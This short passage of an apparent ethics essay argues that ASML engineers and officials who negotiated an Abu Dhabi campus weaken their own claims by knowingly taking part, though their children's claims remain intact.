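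Some individuals weaken their own claims by knowingly taking part. ASML engineers who understand what the company's machines are for, and officials who negotiated the Abu Dhabi campus, have less to complain about than their neighbours, though their participation doesn't weaken their children's claims.
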